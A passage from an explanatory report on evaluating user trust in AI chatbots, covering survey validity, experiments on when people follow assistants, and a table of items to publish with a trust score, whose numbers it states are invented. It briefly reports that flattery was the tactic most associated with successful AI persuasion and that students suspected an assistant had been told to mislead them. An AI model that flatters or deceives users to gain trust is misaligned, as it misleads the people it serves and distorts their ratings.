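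This evidence covers whether people follow advice within a single session, not whether they adopt a product. The Reuters Institute's surveys link trust in chatbots with use, but they can't show which comes first. A company could test its ratings better by asking people how much they trust its assistant, then counting how often they use it over the next month. The ratings would be worth collecting if adding them to data on past use predicted that month's use better than past use alone.

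Ratings can also reveal doubts that don't show up in behaviour. In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback didn't follow the always-right assistant significantly more than the always-wrong one, but they rated the two significantly differently on how likely it was that someone had told the assistant to mislead them. The ratings don't show why students were suspicious, so the next step would be to ask them.

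Discomfort can matter even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues trusted medical answers 0.254 standard deviations less than gardening answers, about three times the gap between correct and incorrect answers. This difference would distort comparisons of accuracy across topics, but it helps designers see where users need more evidence or a referral to a doctor. After people learned the truth, trust also fell more if the chatbot had displayed high confidence, by an average of 0.57 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.41 if it had displayed low confidence.

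Some questions, such as whether to move closer to one's parents, have no answer key. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and studies how people choose between AI advisers whose decisions and values match their own to different degrees. Only the user can say whether an answer addressed their situation or reflected what they care about. An evaluator can still check the facts in such advice, such as the cost of moving.

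Users may also rate personal advice highly because it flatters them, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. An evaluator could reduce this risk by asking specific questions, such as whether the answer mentioned a serious drawback.

### What to publish with a trust score

A trust score should come with enough information for readers to see what raises or lowers it. The table shows what an evaluator might publish for a chatbot that answers health questions. The numbers are invented and assume that 400 people rated each version of the answers.

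| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and scale | "How much do you trust this answer?", 1 to 10, with the slider starting at a random position |
| Raters and conditions | Paid adults without medical training, who could open the links but didn't learn the correct answers |
| Average trust | 7.4 (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 7.6) |
| Effect of one false statement | −0.2 (−0.5 to 0.1) |
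| Effect of a bad link | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Effect of restyling | +0.6 (0.3 to 0.9) |
| Answers people accepted | 79% of correct ones and 66% of wrong ones |
| Accuracy of the same answers | 92% of claims true, corrected for graders' mistakes |
| Citation support | 81% of citations support the claim |
| Graders' performance | Caught 85% of planted errors and flagged 3% of true claims |

This evaluator could use the 7.4 score to track how people feel about the chatbot, but not as evidence that its answers are accurate, because restyling clearly raised the score and a false statement had no clear effect on it. The evaluator should also release the questions, every version of the answers and the individual ratings, with personal details removed, so that other researchers could grade the answers again and look for features the test didn't cover.
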